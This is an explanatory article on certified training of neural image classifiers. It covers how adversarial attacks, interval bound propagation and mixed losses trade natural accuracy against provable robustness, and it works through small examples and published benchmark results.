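# Mixing adversarial and bound-based losses in certified training

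## What does certified training try to minimise, and what can it compute?

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that a computer can prove they resist small input changes. It is usually applied to image classification. A classifier takes an image's pixel values, returns a score called a logit for each class, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Ordinary training produces classifiers that are accurate on normal images, but an attacker can often make them predict a wrong class by changing every pixel by an amount too small to see. Training on these altered images, known as adversarial examples, helps a good deal, but it does not show that a stronger attack would fail.

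Training sets the weights of a certified network. A separate program, the verifier, then tries to prove for one input at a time that no permitted change alters the prediction. Ideally, training would minimise the loss under the worst permitted change. Nobody can compute that loss exactly for networks of practical size, so every method minimises a computable substitute. An attack gives a value that may be too low, while interval arithmetic gives one that is usually too high. The most accurate certified networks under small per-pixel changes are trained with losses that mix the two. These are ReLU networks, which alternate linear layers with the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) applied to each unit.

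### The worst case

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) posed the training problem in the form the field still uses. It starts by fixing a threat model, the set of changes an attacker may make to an input. In the threat model used here, each input coordinate may change by at most ε, the perturbation radius, independently of the others. The permitted inputs therefore fill a box centred on the original (an ℓ∞ ball). Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so ε = 2/255 lets each colour value move by up to two of its 255 brightness steps. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, the box has 3,072 dimensions. A proof for this box does not cover a rotated image, or one brightened by more than ε.

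Let y_t be the logit of the right class t and y_i that of a wrong class i. The logit difference is d_i = y_i − y_t. The network classifies an input correctly when every d_i is negative, and it is robust at that input when every d_i stays negative throughout the box. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, depends on the logits only through these differences:

L = ln(1 + Σ exp(d_i)), summed over the wrong classes.

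It rises whenever any d_i rises. Robust training then becomes a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

minimise over the weights: the average over training examples of [ the maximum of L over all inputs in the box ].

The inner maximum is the worst-case loss. Finding it means attacking the network perfectly, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that perfect attacker. The inner problem is the obstacle, because training would have to solve it for every image on every pass through the data. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, note that even determining the sign of the worst logit difference is NP-hard, and that computing the exact worst-case loss is just as hard.

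A network small enough to check by hand shows what the approximations do. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1 (so the original input is the origin and ε = 1), and two classes. Its layers compute

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2),

d = 2·ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2) + ReLU(h1 − h2) − 5.

The exact maximum of d is −3. If h1 and h2 are both positive, their sum is 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one of them is positive, the sum equals that unit's value, which is also at most 2. The first ReLU in d is therefore always zero. The second is largest when h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, at the corner (1, 1), where d = 2 − 5 = −3. The logit difference is therefore negative for every input in the box, so the network is robust, and its worst-case loss is ln(1 + e⁻³) = 0.049.

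### A lower bound from attacks

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point of the box and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. It then moves each coordinate by a fixed step η in whichever direction raises the loss, and clips any coordinate that has left the box back to the boundary. In symbols,

x ← clip( x + η · sign(∇ₓ L) ),

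repeated for a set number of steps, often from several random starts. The loss at the point it finds is the adversarial loss. Since that point lies inside the box, the adversarial loss can never exceed the worst-case loss.

In the example, suppose PGD starts at (0.2, 0.1) with η = 0.5. There d = −4.8 and only x2 affects it, so the first step leads to (0.2, 0.6). Now h2 is zero and increasing either input raises d. The second step, after clipping, gives (0.7, 1) with d = −3.3, and the third reaches the exact maximum, d = −3 at (1, 1). If PGD starts at (−0.5, 0.2) instead, h1 and h2 are both zero and so is the gradient, so PGD stays at that point, with d = −5 and a loss of 0.007. The region where the gradient is zero fills five eighths of the box, so a single random start fails more often than it succeeds, but ten random starts all fail less than 1% of the time.

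Real networks are harder to survey. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly concentrated, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima, but acknowledged that isolated higher ones might exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of one. A small convolutional network still classifies a handwritten eight correctly after 200 PGD steps with ten restarts at ε = 0.1, but exhaustive search found a change within the same limit that makes the network classify it as a two.

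PGD's shortfall can be modest. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) ran an exact verifier on a small CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. PGD had found errors on 48.23% of the test images and the verifier found them on at least 49.84%, so PGD had missed a working attack on at least 1.6% of the images. That makes PGD a rather good estimate of the worst case here, though it still can't prove that any single image is robust.

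### An upper bound from intervals

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, works from the other side. It sends the whole box through the network, one layer at a time, and after each layer encloses everything that could come out in a new box with sides parallel to the axes. A centre c and a radius r, one value of each per unit, describe the box. For a linear layer with weights W and offsets b,

new centre = W·c + b, new radius = |W|·r,

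where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends of each interval:

l = max(0, c − r), u = max(0, c + r), new centre = (l + u)/2, new radius = (u − l)/2.

This takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, as Gowal and colleagues point out, so it is practical to repeat at every training step. Applying it to the example gives the following.

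| Quantity | Centre | Radius | IBP range | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 | 0 | 2 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| h1 and h2 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| h1 + h2 − 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 0 |
| h1 − h2 | 0 | 2 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| ReLU(h1 − h2) | 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| d | −2 | 3 | −5 to 1 | −5 to −3 |

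IBP's upper bound on d is +1, so it cannot prove that the network is robust, although the network is. The error enters at h1 + h2 − 2. Each of h1 and h2 can reach 2, but h1 does so only at (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, −1), and a box cannot represent that they never do so together. The bound on this sum is therefore 2 too high, and the final layer doubles that excess to 4, which is the whole gap between the true maximum of −3 and IBP's bound of +1. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar case with a one-layer network, where the true maximum is −0.3 and the box bound is 0.6.

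The IBP loss is the cross-entropy computed on these upper bounds. Here it is ln(1 + e¹) = 1.313, some 27 times the worst-case loss of 0.049. Because cross-entropy depends only on the logit differences and rises with each of them, an upper bound on every difference gives an upper bound on the loss. Hence, for any network and any input,

adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ IBP loss.

Gowal and colleagues merge the subtraction of logits into the last linear layer and bound each logit difference directly, as the example does, because bounding the two logits separately and then subtracting would count any uncertainty they share twice. The bounds are often too loose to be useful on an arbitrary network, but training a network to minimise the IBP loss makes them tighter. For their handwritten-digit network at ε = 0.3, Gowal and colleagues bounded the error under attack at 8.21% with IBP alone,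 and at 8.05% with an exact solver that needs far more computation.

### Proofs, and three kinds of accuracy

Used after training, IBP is an incomplete verifier. It proves robustness when its upper bounds on all the logit differences are negative, but leaves the question undecided when any of them is positive, as in the example. Other incomplete verifiers prove more by using tighter enclosures than boxes, but need more computation. A complete verifier decides every case if it has enough time, usually by branch-and-bound, which splits an undecided problem into smaller ones and bounds each. It would prove that the network in the example is robust. However, its worst-case running time grows exponentially with network size, so large networks may take too long to verify.

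Researchers report three accuracies for a trained network, each as a percentage of a test set. Natural accuracy is the share of unchanged inputs that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack, and certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved that the network is correct throughout the box. The share of inputs on which the network is actually robust lies between the last two. If the verifier times out on an input, that input counts as uncertified, so certified accuracy depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network.

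Although PGD estimates the worst case well, a network trained on the adversarial loss alone can be hard to certify, even with a strong complete verifier. *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), includes a PGD-trained network with 88.67% natural and 72.41% adversarial accuracy at 2/255 on CIFAR-10. When Mao, Balauca and Vechev gave a branch-and-bound verifier 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten test images, it certified none of them.

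If the ten images are a random sample, ten failures are still compatible with up to about a quarter of all images being certifiable. But Mao and colleagues report the same result for every adversarially trained network they tried, with two training methods on each of five combinations of dataset and radius. One of these networks classifies 98.97% of handwritten digits correctly under attack at ε = 0.1. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, also writes that verifiers fail to certify adversarially trained networks in reasonable time, despite steady progress in verifiers.

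The failure is due to the network's size. CNN7, the network in these tests, has seven layers and over ten million parameters. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) applied an improved verifier to smaller networks, most of them adversarially trained. On one CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the verifier certified 49.0% of the images, and attacks had shown that no more than 50.0% could be certified. On another, it certified 54.5%, with an upper limit of 65.0%. So adversarial training can produce networks that a verifier can handle, provided they are small.

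Much of the difficulty comes from unstable ReLUs, units that may be on or off depending on where in the box the input lies. A complete verifier may have to consider both states of each one, so each additional unstable unit can double the number of cases. Training on IBP bounds leaves far fewer unstable units. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues estimated that the share of unstable units in an IBP-trained network was about a third of that in a network trained with EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training. Certified training does not remove the difficulty entirely. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that a leading verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks drawn from networks trained this way.

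IBP training on its own has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to PGD training. In the same benchmark at 2/255, the IBP-trained CNN7 has 56.10% adversarial accuracy and 55.99% certified accuracy, so nearly every image it classifies correctly under attack is also provably robust. But its natural accuracy is 67.49%, about 21 points below that of the PGD-trained network.

### Making IBP training work

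Training on the IBP loss at the full radius from the start tends to diverge or settle on a useless solution. Gowal and colleagues found they had to start at ε = 0, where the IBP loss equals the ordinary loss, and slowly raise the radius to its target. Later versions of this warmup took hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data). In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) traced the need for a long warmup to two causes and shortened CIFAR-10 training to a total of 160 epochs.

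One cause is that the bounds widen rapidly from layer to layer even before training begins. With random starting weights, a linear layer and the ReLU before it multiply the average width of the intervals by (n/2)·E|W|, where n is the number of inputs to each unit and E|W| is the average absolute weight. Under a common default initialisation, this factor is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor 1.

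The other cause is a bias towards dead units. A ReLU that is off throughout the box outputs zero, so its interval has no width. Training on bounds therefore tends to switch units off, and a network with too many dead units classifies badly. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs to a stable mean and variance, counteracts this by shifting the intervals back towards zero. Shi and colleagues apply it after every layer except the last. They also add two penalty terms during the warmup. One penalises a layer when its average interval grows too wide compared with the input box, and the other when its active and inactive units contribute too unequally to its mean and variance. Both terms shrink to zero as ε reaches its target.

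Batch normalisation, the new initialisation and the penalties work best together. For CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy was 30.6% with none of them, 33.0% with batch normalisation throughout, and 34.4% with the initialisation and penalties as well. The new initialisation without the penalties did slightly worse than batch normalisation alone. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) observe in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that all state-of-the-art methods now use the regularisation of Shi and colleagues, so the mixed losses start from the same base as plain IBP.

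Most of them also use ℓ1 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. Mao and colleagues add it to reduce overfitting, but it may also help because, by the radius formula, smaller absolute weights make narrower boxes. Its effect on plain IBP training is small and depends on the perturbation radius. At 2/255, the best setting raised certified accuracy from 55.45% to 55.99%, while a penalty five times as strong lowered it to 54.11%. At 8/255, the only penalty they report lowered it by almost a percentage point.

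## Why do sound losses cost accuracy, and does a training loss need to be sound?

The IBP loss is sound, meaning it can never fall below the worst-case loss. If its value on a training image is below ln 2, the network is provably robust at that image. But training with this loss reduces accuracy. In the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, CNN7's natural accuracy at 2/255 was about 21 points lower with IBP training than with PGD training. Robustness alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the PGD-trained network also does better under attack. The usual explanation is over-regularisation, in which training has to bring loose bounds down and does so partly by suppressing features that the network could have used safely.

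### Two ways to lower the IBP loss

IBP encloses each logit difference in an interval with centre c_i and radius r_i. The upper bound is c_i + r_i, so

IBP loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(c_i + r_i)), summed over the wrong classes.

Müller and colleagues interpret the centre as an accuracy term and the radius as a robustness term. The centre is close to the logit difference at the middle of the box, so lowering it improves the prediction there. The radius limits how far a permitted change could move the logit difference. The loss depends only on their sum, so a training step that cuts a radius by 1 and raises the centre by 0.9 lowers the loss, even though it makes the prediction on the unchanged image worse.

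The split is only approximate, because every unstable ReLU shifts the centre. In the two-input example from the previous section, all the ReLUs are unstable, and IBP puts the centre of d at −2, while the network's output at the origin is −5. Networks trained on IBP bounds have few unstable ReLUs, so the approximation is good for them.

The same example shows how a loose radius distorts training. The true maximum of d is −3, where the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to d is 0.05. At IBP's bound of +1, the slope is 0.73. An image that the network already classifies correctly throughout the box therefore influences the next update about 15 times as much as it would under its true worst-case loss.

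On real networks, Müller and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the directions in which the robust loss and ordinary cross-entropy would move the weights, where 1 means the directions agree and 0 means they are unrelated. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the similarity was 0.56 for a network trained with IBP and 0.81 for one trained with SABR, which applies IBP only to a small box around an attack point.

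### How boxes grow

When all the inputs to a linear layer have the same radius, IBP multiplies that radius by the ℓ1 norm of each output's row in the weight matrix, which is the sum of the row's absolute weights. Because IBP ignores the signs of the weights, contributions that would cancel in the exact computation add up in the bound. These factors multiply across layers, so the radius grows exponentially with depth.

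Müller and colleagues measured the average row sum in every layer of CNN7 networks trained at 2/255, with batch normalisation folded into the weights. In the PGD-trained network it was 4.56 in the first layer and 40.07 in the last, and the seven averages multiply to about 350 million before the ReLUs shrink anything. IBP training lowered the first-layer average to 0.64 but raised the last-layer average to 97.20, even though IBP is supposed to keep boxes small. The row sum is probably misleading in the last layer because it assumes equal radii. Most ReLUs in an IBP-trained network are off throughout the box and pass on a radius of zero, so large weights on those units add nothing to the bound.

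ReLUs make the growth depend on the size of the box. A ReLU that stays on leaves the radius unchanged, and one that stays off outputs a radius of zero. An unstable ReLU whose input has centre c and radius r outputs values from 0 to c + r, so its output radius is (c + r)/2. When the centres are distributed symmetrically around zero, the average output radius is exactly half the input radius, whatever the size of the box. Shi and colleagues assumed this symmetry for their initialisation, and it suits random starting weights. But after training, more ReLUs are off than on, so the centres tend to be negative.

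For that situation Müller and colleagues prove that the average output radius grows faster than linearly in the input radius. Their theorem assumes that a centre of −z is more likely than a centre of +z, for every positive z. To see why it holds, consider how quickly each unit's output radius rises as r increases: at rate 1 if the unit is on, ½ if it is unstable, and 0 if it is off. Enlarging the box makes more units unstable. Units with a centre at −r speed up from 0 to ½, and units with a centre at +r slow down from 1 to ½. By assumption there are more units at −r, so the average rate rises. In symbols, if p is the density of the centres, the second derivative of the average output radius is

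½ · (p(−r) − p(r)) > 0.

If the centres follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, doubling the input radius from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the average output radius by 4.8.

This compounds over several layers. Müller and colleagues found that the error of the IBP loss grew roughly exponentially with the size of the box in their IBP-trained network. In a PGD-trained network it grew only slightly faster than linearly, which they attribute to the large share of unstable ReLUs, whose radii grow at a constant rate. So for networks trained on bounds, even a moderately smaller box removes much of the radius term.

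### What over-regularised networks look like

The pressure to keep radii small leaves traces that researchers can measure. Müller and colleagues counted the states of the ReLUs in three CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, averaged over all layers and test images:

| Training | On at the unchanged image | On throughout the box | Off throughout the box | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2% | 25.6% | 73.2% | 1.18% |
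| SABR | 35.9% | 34.3% | 62.0% | 3.67% |
| PGD | 36.5% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 65.5% |

About a quarter of the units in the IBP-trained network are active on a typical image, compared with more than a third in the networks trained with SABR and PGD. The SABR network has nearly as many active units as the PGD network, but less than a tenth as many unstable ones. The counts of unstable units rely on IBP bounds, which are loose, so the 65.5% for PGD includes units that no permitted change to the image would switch on or off.

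A network with fewer active units can still be more accurate. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues found that TAPS and MTL-IBP, two methods with mixed losses, leave fewer units active than IBP but have higher natural and certified accuracy. At ε = 0.3, they leave more units active than IBP does. Which units training switches off may matter more than how many.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, proposed a more direct measure, propagation tightness. It is the radius of the smallest box that contains all the network's outputs, divided by the radius that IBP computes. A value of 1 means that IBP's box is exact, and a value near 0 means that it is far too large. For a purely linear network with layers W1 and W2 the two radii are

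smallest box: |W2·W1|·ε, IBP: |W2|·|W1|·ε,

so the only difference is whether the absolute values come after the multiplication or before it. Suppose the first layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and the second layer computes the sum and the difference of those. The outputs are 2·x1 and 2·x2. With inputs between −1 and 1 their true radius is 2, but IBP gives 4, so the tightness is 0.5.

The tightness is 1 only if no paths cancel, so all paths from a given input to a given output must have the same sign, where a path's sign is the sign of the product of its weights. If no weight is zero, this leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in a d × d product matrix free, or 19 out of 100 when d is 10. Any two outputs must then change in the same direction for every input, or in opposite directions for every input. Among any three classes, at least two would therefore have logits that change in the same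 direction as each other, whichever pixel is changed. The sizes of the changes could still differ, but this is a severe restriction on a classifier.

Random starting weights are far from meeting this condition. In a two-layer linear network with 500 hidden units, the ratio of the expected radii is about 0.056, and it falls exponentially as layers are added. The initialisation of Shi and colleagues rescales the weights, which changes both radii by the same factor. It therefore stops boxes from growing but doesn't make them tighter, so the tightness has to come from training.

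The smallest box is intractable to compute in a ReLU network, so Mao and colleagues fix each ReLU in the state it has at the image, which makes the network linear nearby, and measure tightness for a very small box. On a small network where they could also compute the exact tightness, the average error was at most 0.5% for ε up to 0.05. They then compared training methods on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. The table includes IBP-R, which adds a weak penalty based on IBP bounds to adversarial training. The accuracies for IBP-R come from its original publication.

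| Radius | Training | Tightness | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| 8/255 | PGD | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| 8/255 | IBP-R | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

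Natural accuracy falls as tightness rises at both radii. Certified accuracy at 2/255 is highest for IBP-R, whose IBP boxes are about 30 times too wide, so a network can be provably robust without tight IBP bounds. At 8/255, the two networks with high tightness have higher certified accuracy. On a smaller network, Mao and colleagues found that the extra tightness from IBP training lowered certified accuracy for ε up to 0.005 and raised it for ε of 0.01 and above (2/255 is about 0.008). In their later benchmark, methods with lower tightness consistently have higher certified accuracy at small radii, but there is no clear relation at large radii.

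The methods in these comparisons also differ in other ways, so the comparisons do not prove that tightness causes the loss of accuracy. Mao and colleagues provide stronger evidence by training networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP and measuring certified accuracy on the training images. Accuracy peaked at seven layers and then dropped, while tightness began to rise again. Since more layers should make the training images easier to fit, the deeper networks apparently used their extra capacity to keep the bounds tight. Widening CNN7 instead gave steady but diminishing gains.

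### Why tighter bounds did not solve the problem

Training on tighter bounds does not necessarily improve certified accuracy. Linear relaxations, which verifiers already use, give tighter bounds than IBP by enclosing each unstable ReLU between two sloping lines instead of two constants. The bounds then retain some information about how units depend on the same inputs, so they capture part of the cancellation that IBP misses. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. IBP, the loosest, gave the best certified accuracy in five of six combinations of dataset and network. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, a small convolutional network reached 86.8% with IBP but only 70.2% with CROWN, the tightest relaxation they tested.

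With a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation could not give lower certified accuracy than a looser one, because it certifies every image that the looser one does, whatever the weights. Yet hBox, which is strictly tighter than IBP, reached only 83.7% on the same task. Gradient descent must therefore be finding worse weights, and Jovanović and colleagues point to two features of the loss that would cause this.

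One reason sound losses cost accuracy is that some bounds are discontinuous in the network's weights. CROWN uses either the constant 0 or the input itself as the lower line of an unstable ReLU, whichever leaves the smaller area. Suppose y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the only trainable parameter. For every w between −1 and 1, the true minimum of y is 1. CROWN's lower bound is also 1 while w is at most 0, but once w is positive, CROWN switches lines and the bound becomes w. An update from w = −0.01 to w = 0.01 therefore drops the bound from 1 to 0.01. The gradient just before the jump is zero, so it does not reflect the drop. A network with thousands of ReLUs has many such jumps.

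The other is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bounds are as a function of the weights. When the first layer's weights move along a straight line, IBP's bounds change piecewise linearly, while CROWN's are ratios of polynomials. The degree of these polynomials can reach 60,000 in a network with three linear layers of 100 units, though real networks may stay well below that limit. Such functions can have many poor local optima. DeepZ, a relaxation with no jumps but the same high sensitivity, also trained worse than IBP. When Jovanović and colleagues modified relaxations to improve one property, they usually made another worse, and none of the modified relaxations outperformed IBP.

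*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* later supported their diagnosis. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) averaged the gradient over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out jumps and shallow local optima in the loss. On a five-layer network with 1.25 million parameters at 2/255, training this way with DeepPoly bounds (mathematically equivalent to CROWN's) gave 59.34% certified accuracy, against 56.36% for MTL-IBP. Even without smoothing, DeepPoly outperformed plain IBP on a narrower version of that network, 53.16% to 45.36%, so the paradox does not always hold.

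The remaining obstacle is that computing DeepPoly bounds at every training step takes too much computation for Balauca and colleagues to have applied the method to CNN7. As of 2026, Kaulen and colleagues still describe IBP as the basis of the best-performing methods.

### The case for an unsound loss

The other way to reduce over-regularisation is to keep IBP and give up soundness. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes unsound methods as aiming for a more precise estimate of the worst-case loss, even though that estimate may be too low. The training loss does not need to be sound because the verifier never uses it. The verifier computes its own bounds from the finished weights and an image, so if it proves that the network is robust at that image, the proof holds however the weights were trained. A badly chosen loss can produce an inaccurate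 network, or one that the verifier fails to certify, but it cannot produce a false certificate.

Even with a sound loss, someone still has to run a verifier after training. The bounds computed in training apply to training images and to weights that change at the next update, while certified accuracy is measured on test images with the final weights.

Soundness mattered more when that verifier was IBP itself. A network with loose IBP bounds had poor certified accuracy however robust it was, so training had to tighten those bounds. Branch-and-bound verifiers can certify networks on which IBP fails, so they don't need much of that tightness. Müller and colleagues tested this by training a series of CIFAR-10 networks with SABR on smaller and smaller boxes. At full size, which is plain IBP training, the two verifiers certified similar accuracy. As the boxes shrank, accuracy certified by IBP fell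 quickly, while accuracy certified by branch-and-bound rose at first.

On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, Mao and colleagues report 78.82% natural and 64.41% certified accuracy for MTL-IBP, 11 and 8 points higher than for IBP.

### What training loses without soundness

A sound loss also lets researchers track robustness during training. In IBP training, the share of images whose upper bounds are all negative is a guaranteed minimum for the share that is robust, and computing it requires no extra computation. Researchers can follow this share on held-out images and keep the best version of the network. A low mixed loss gives no such guarantee, because the attack may have missed the worst input. Running IBP separately helps little, since networks trained with a mixed loss have loose IBP bounds by design. Mao and colleagues note that MTL-IBP provides no metric for choosing among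 versions of a network, so they average the weights over part of the training run instead.

Tuning is also harder. Ideally, a researcher comparing a hundred settings would run the complete verifier on every resulting network, but Kaulen and colleagues call this computationally infeasible. They use a faster, incomplete verifier during the search. It may underrate networks whose robustness only branch-and-bound can prove, so the search could miss some good settings.

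The more serious risk is that nobody can certify the finished network. In the experiment by Müller and colleagues, the accuracy certified by branch-and-bound rose at first as the boxes shrank, then fell once they became too small. De Palma and colleagues expect a loss close to the adversarial loss to produce networks that are hard to verify even with complete verifiers. Some of this difficulty appears in successful networks too. In the benchmark of Mao and colleagues at 2/255, the gap between adversarial and certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the attacks failed to break but the verifier could not certify, is 0.11 percentage points for IBP and 3.28 for MTL-IBP.

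How far a loss can safely move away from IBP therefore depends on the verifier. De Palma and colleagues advise choosing the mixture that makes the network easiest to certify with the intended verifier, while preserving as much natural accuracy as possible. The IBP bounds need more weight when the verifier is less precise or the radius is larger, since branch-and-bound is less effective at larger radii. At 8/255, MTL-IBP has only slightly higher certified accuracy than plain IBP (35.41% against 35.28%), but its natural accuracy is almost six points higher.

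## How did the first methods combine attacks with bounds?

The first methods to soften a bound-based loss combined it with the ordinary training loss rather than with an attack. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) introduced DiffAI, which trains on a weighted sum of the loss on the unchanged image and a loss computed on bounds. DiffAI computes the bounds with abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that runs a program on a whole set of inputs at once. IBP is a simple case of this technique, and DiffAI could also use tighter enclosures than boxes. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev used DiffAI to train large certifiably robust networks.

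Besides raising the perturbation radius gradually, Gowal and colleagues changed the weighting during training:

loss = κ · (loss on the unchanged image) + (1 − κ) · (IBP loss).

The weight κ starts at 1, which is ordinary training, and falls slowly to ½. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this gave 32.04% certified accuracy, up from the previous best of 21.78%. Gowal and colleagues also trained the first provably robust network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Its certified accuracy at 1/255 was 6.13%, compared with 0.1% for always guessing the same class.

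Gowal and colleagues chose the weighting for stability and natural accuracy, but it also makes the loss unsound, because the loss on the unchanged image is equivalent to an adversarial loss from a zero-step attack. In the two-input example from the first section, the loss on the unchanged input is 0.007 and the IBP loss is 1.313. Their average of 0.66 is still far above the worst-case loss of 0.049, but it would fall below the worst case if training made the IBP bounds exact.

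The loss on the unchanged image depends only on the network's prediction for that image, so only the loss from the loose bounds trains the network to be robust. An adversarial loss, by contrast, falls when the network becomes more robust.

### COLT: attacks inside a bounded region

An early method by Xiao and colleagues (2019) added two penalties to adversarial training, one on unstable ReLUs and one on the absolute values of the weights, so that an exact verifier would have fewer cases to consider. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) reports that the method reached 61.12% natural and 45.93% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

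*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) used bounds for a network's early layers and attacks for its later ones. The method, COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training), computes a region that contains everything the early layers can output, then attacks the later layers from inside that region.

The region is a zonotope. It describes each unit as a centre plus a weighted sum of terms that range from −1 to 1, and different units can share the same terms. That lets it keep some of the cancellation that a box loses. Each unstable ReLU adds a new term for its own approximation error. In the two-input example, the standard zonotope for the first layer is

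h1 = ½(x1 + x2) + ½ + ½·t1, h2 = ½(x1 − x2) + ½ + ½·t2,

where t1 and t2 are the new terms. Adding the two lines cancels x2 and leaves h1 + h2 = x1 + 1 + ½(t1 + t2), which is at most 3. The true maximum is 2 and IBP's bound is 4.

An attack inside this region varies x1, x2, t1 and t2. The highest logit difference it can find is −2, at h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, a combination that no real input produces. This is higher than the true maximum of −3 but still negative, whereas IBP's bound is +1. On a real network the attack may also miss the worst point of the region, so COLT's loss can be either above or below the true worst-case loss.

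Training proceeds in stages. The first stage is adversarial training on the input box, with a penalty on unstable units. COLT then freezes the first layer, encloses its outputs in a zonotope, and trains the remaining layers against attacks inside it. Next it freezes the second layer, and so on. At stage j, after a gradual transition from the previous stage, it minimises

(highest loss found in the region after layer j) + ρ · Σ (−l)·u + (penalty on absolute weights).

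The sum runs over the unstable units of layer j + 1, whose inputs range from l to u, and ρ is the weight of the penalty. For each unit, (−l)·u is the area of the zonotope's approximation to the ReLU.

The drawback of this scheme is that no gradient reaches the layers that determine the region. Their weights are frozen, so if they produce a needlessly large region, the later layers must train on it, even where a small change to an early weight would shrink it. Unfreezing the early layers would not give them a useful gradient, because the attack returns a single point, and the loss at that point does not show how the region's boundary depends on their weights. The penalty helps only a little, because at each stage it trains only one layer, the next to be frozen, to produce a smaller region. TAPS, a later method, adds a gradient connector so that the early and later layers can train together.

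COLT is also slow. When De Palma and colleagues ran the original code, training took 48 hours for the 2/255 network, which has four hidden layers and an output layer, and 12.5 hours for the smaller 8/255 network. The larger network needs four stages, each with its own zonotopes. Computing linear bounds exactly for every unit takes about as much computation as running the network once per input coordinate, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates.

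Balunović and Vechev avoided most of that computation by estimating the zonotope's widths. A unit's radius is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Multiplying the coefficients by independent random numbers from a standard Cauchy distribution and adding the results gives another Cauchy variable, whose scale equals the radius. The median absolute value of many such sums estimates this radius. The estimate may be too low, so even the bounds used in COLT's loss are not guaranteed to hold during training.

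Much of the 48 hours was due to the software. When De Palma and colleagues rewrote COLT in JAX, another machine-learning library, the same training took 8.5 hours. Certifying the whole test set can add several days, according to the notes to COLT's published code (SRI Lab, ETH Zurich, 2020). COLT is also laborious to tune, because the penalty weight, training radius and learning rate can differ at every stage.

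At 2/255, COLT reached 78.4% natural and 60.5% certified accuracy, compared with 71.5% and 54.0% for the best concurrent results. At 8/255, its certified accuracy was 27.5%, below the 32.04% that Gowal and colleagues had already obtained with IBP.

### AdvIBP: two objectives

*Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (Fan and Li, 2020) introduced AdvIBP, which keeps IBP bounds on the whole network but pairs them with an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM is roughly PGD with a single large step. AdvIBP treats the adversarial loss and the IBP loss as separate objectives, because minimizing a sum with fixed weights can improve one at the expense of the other.

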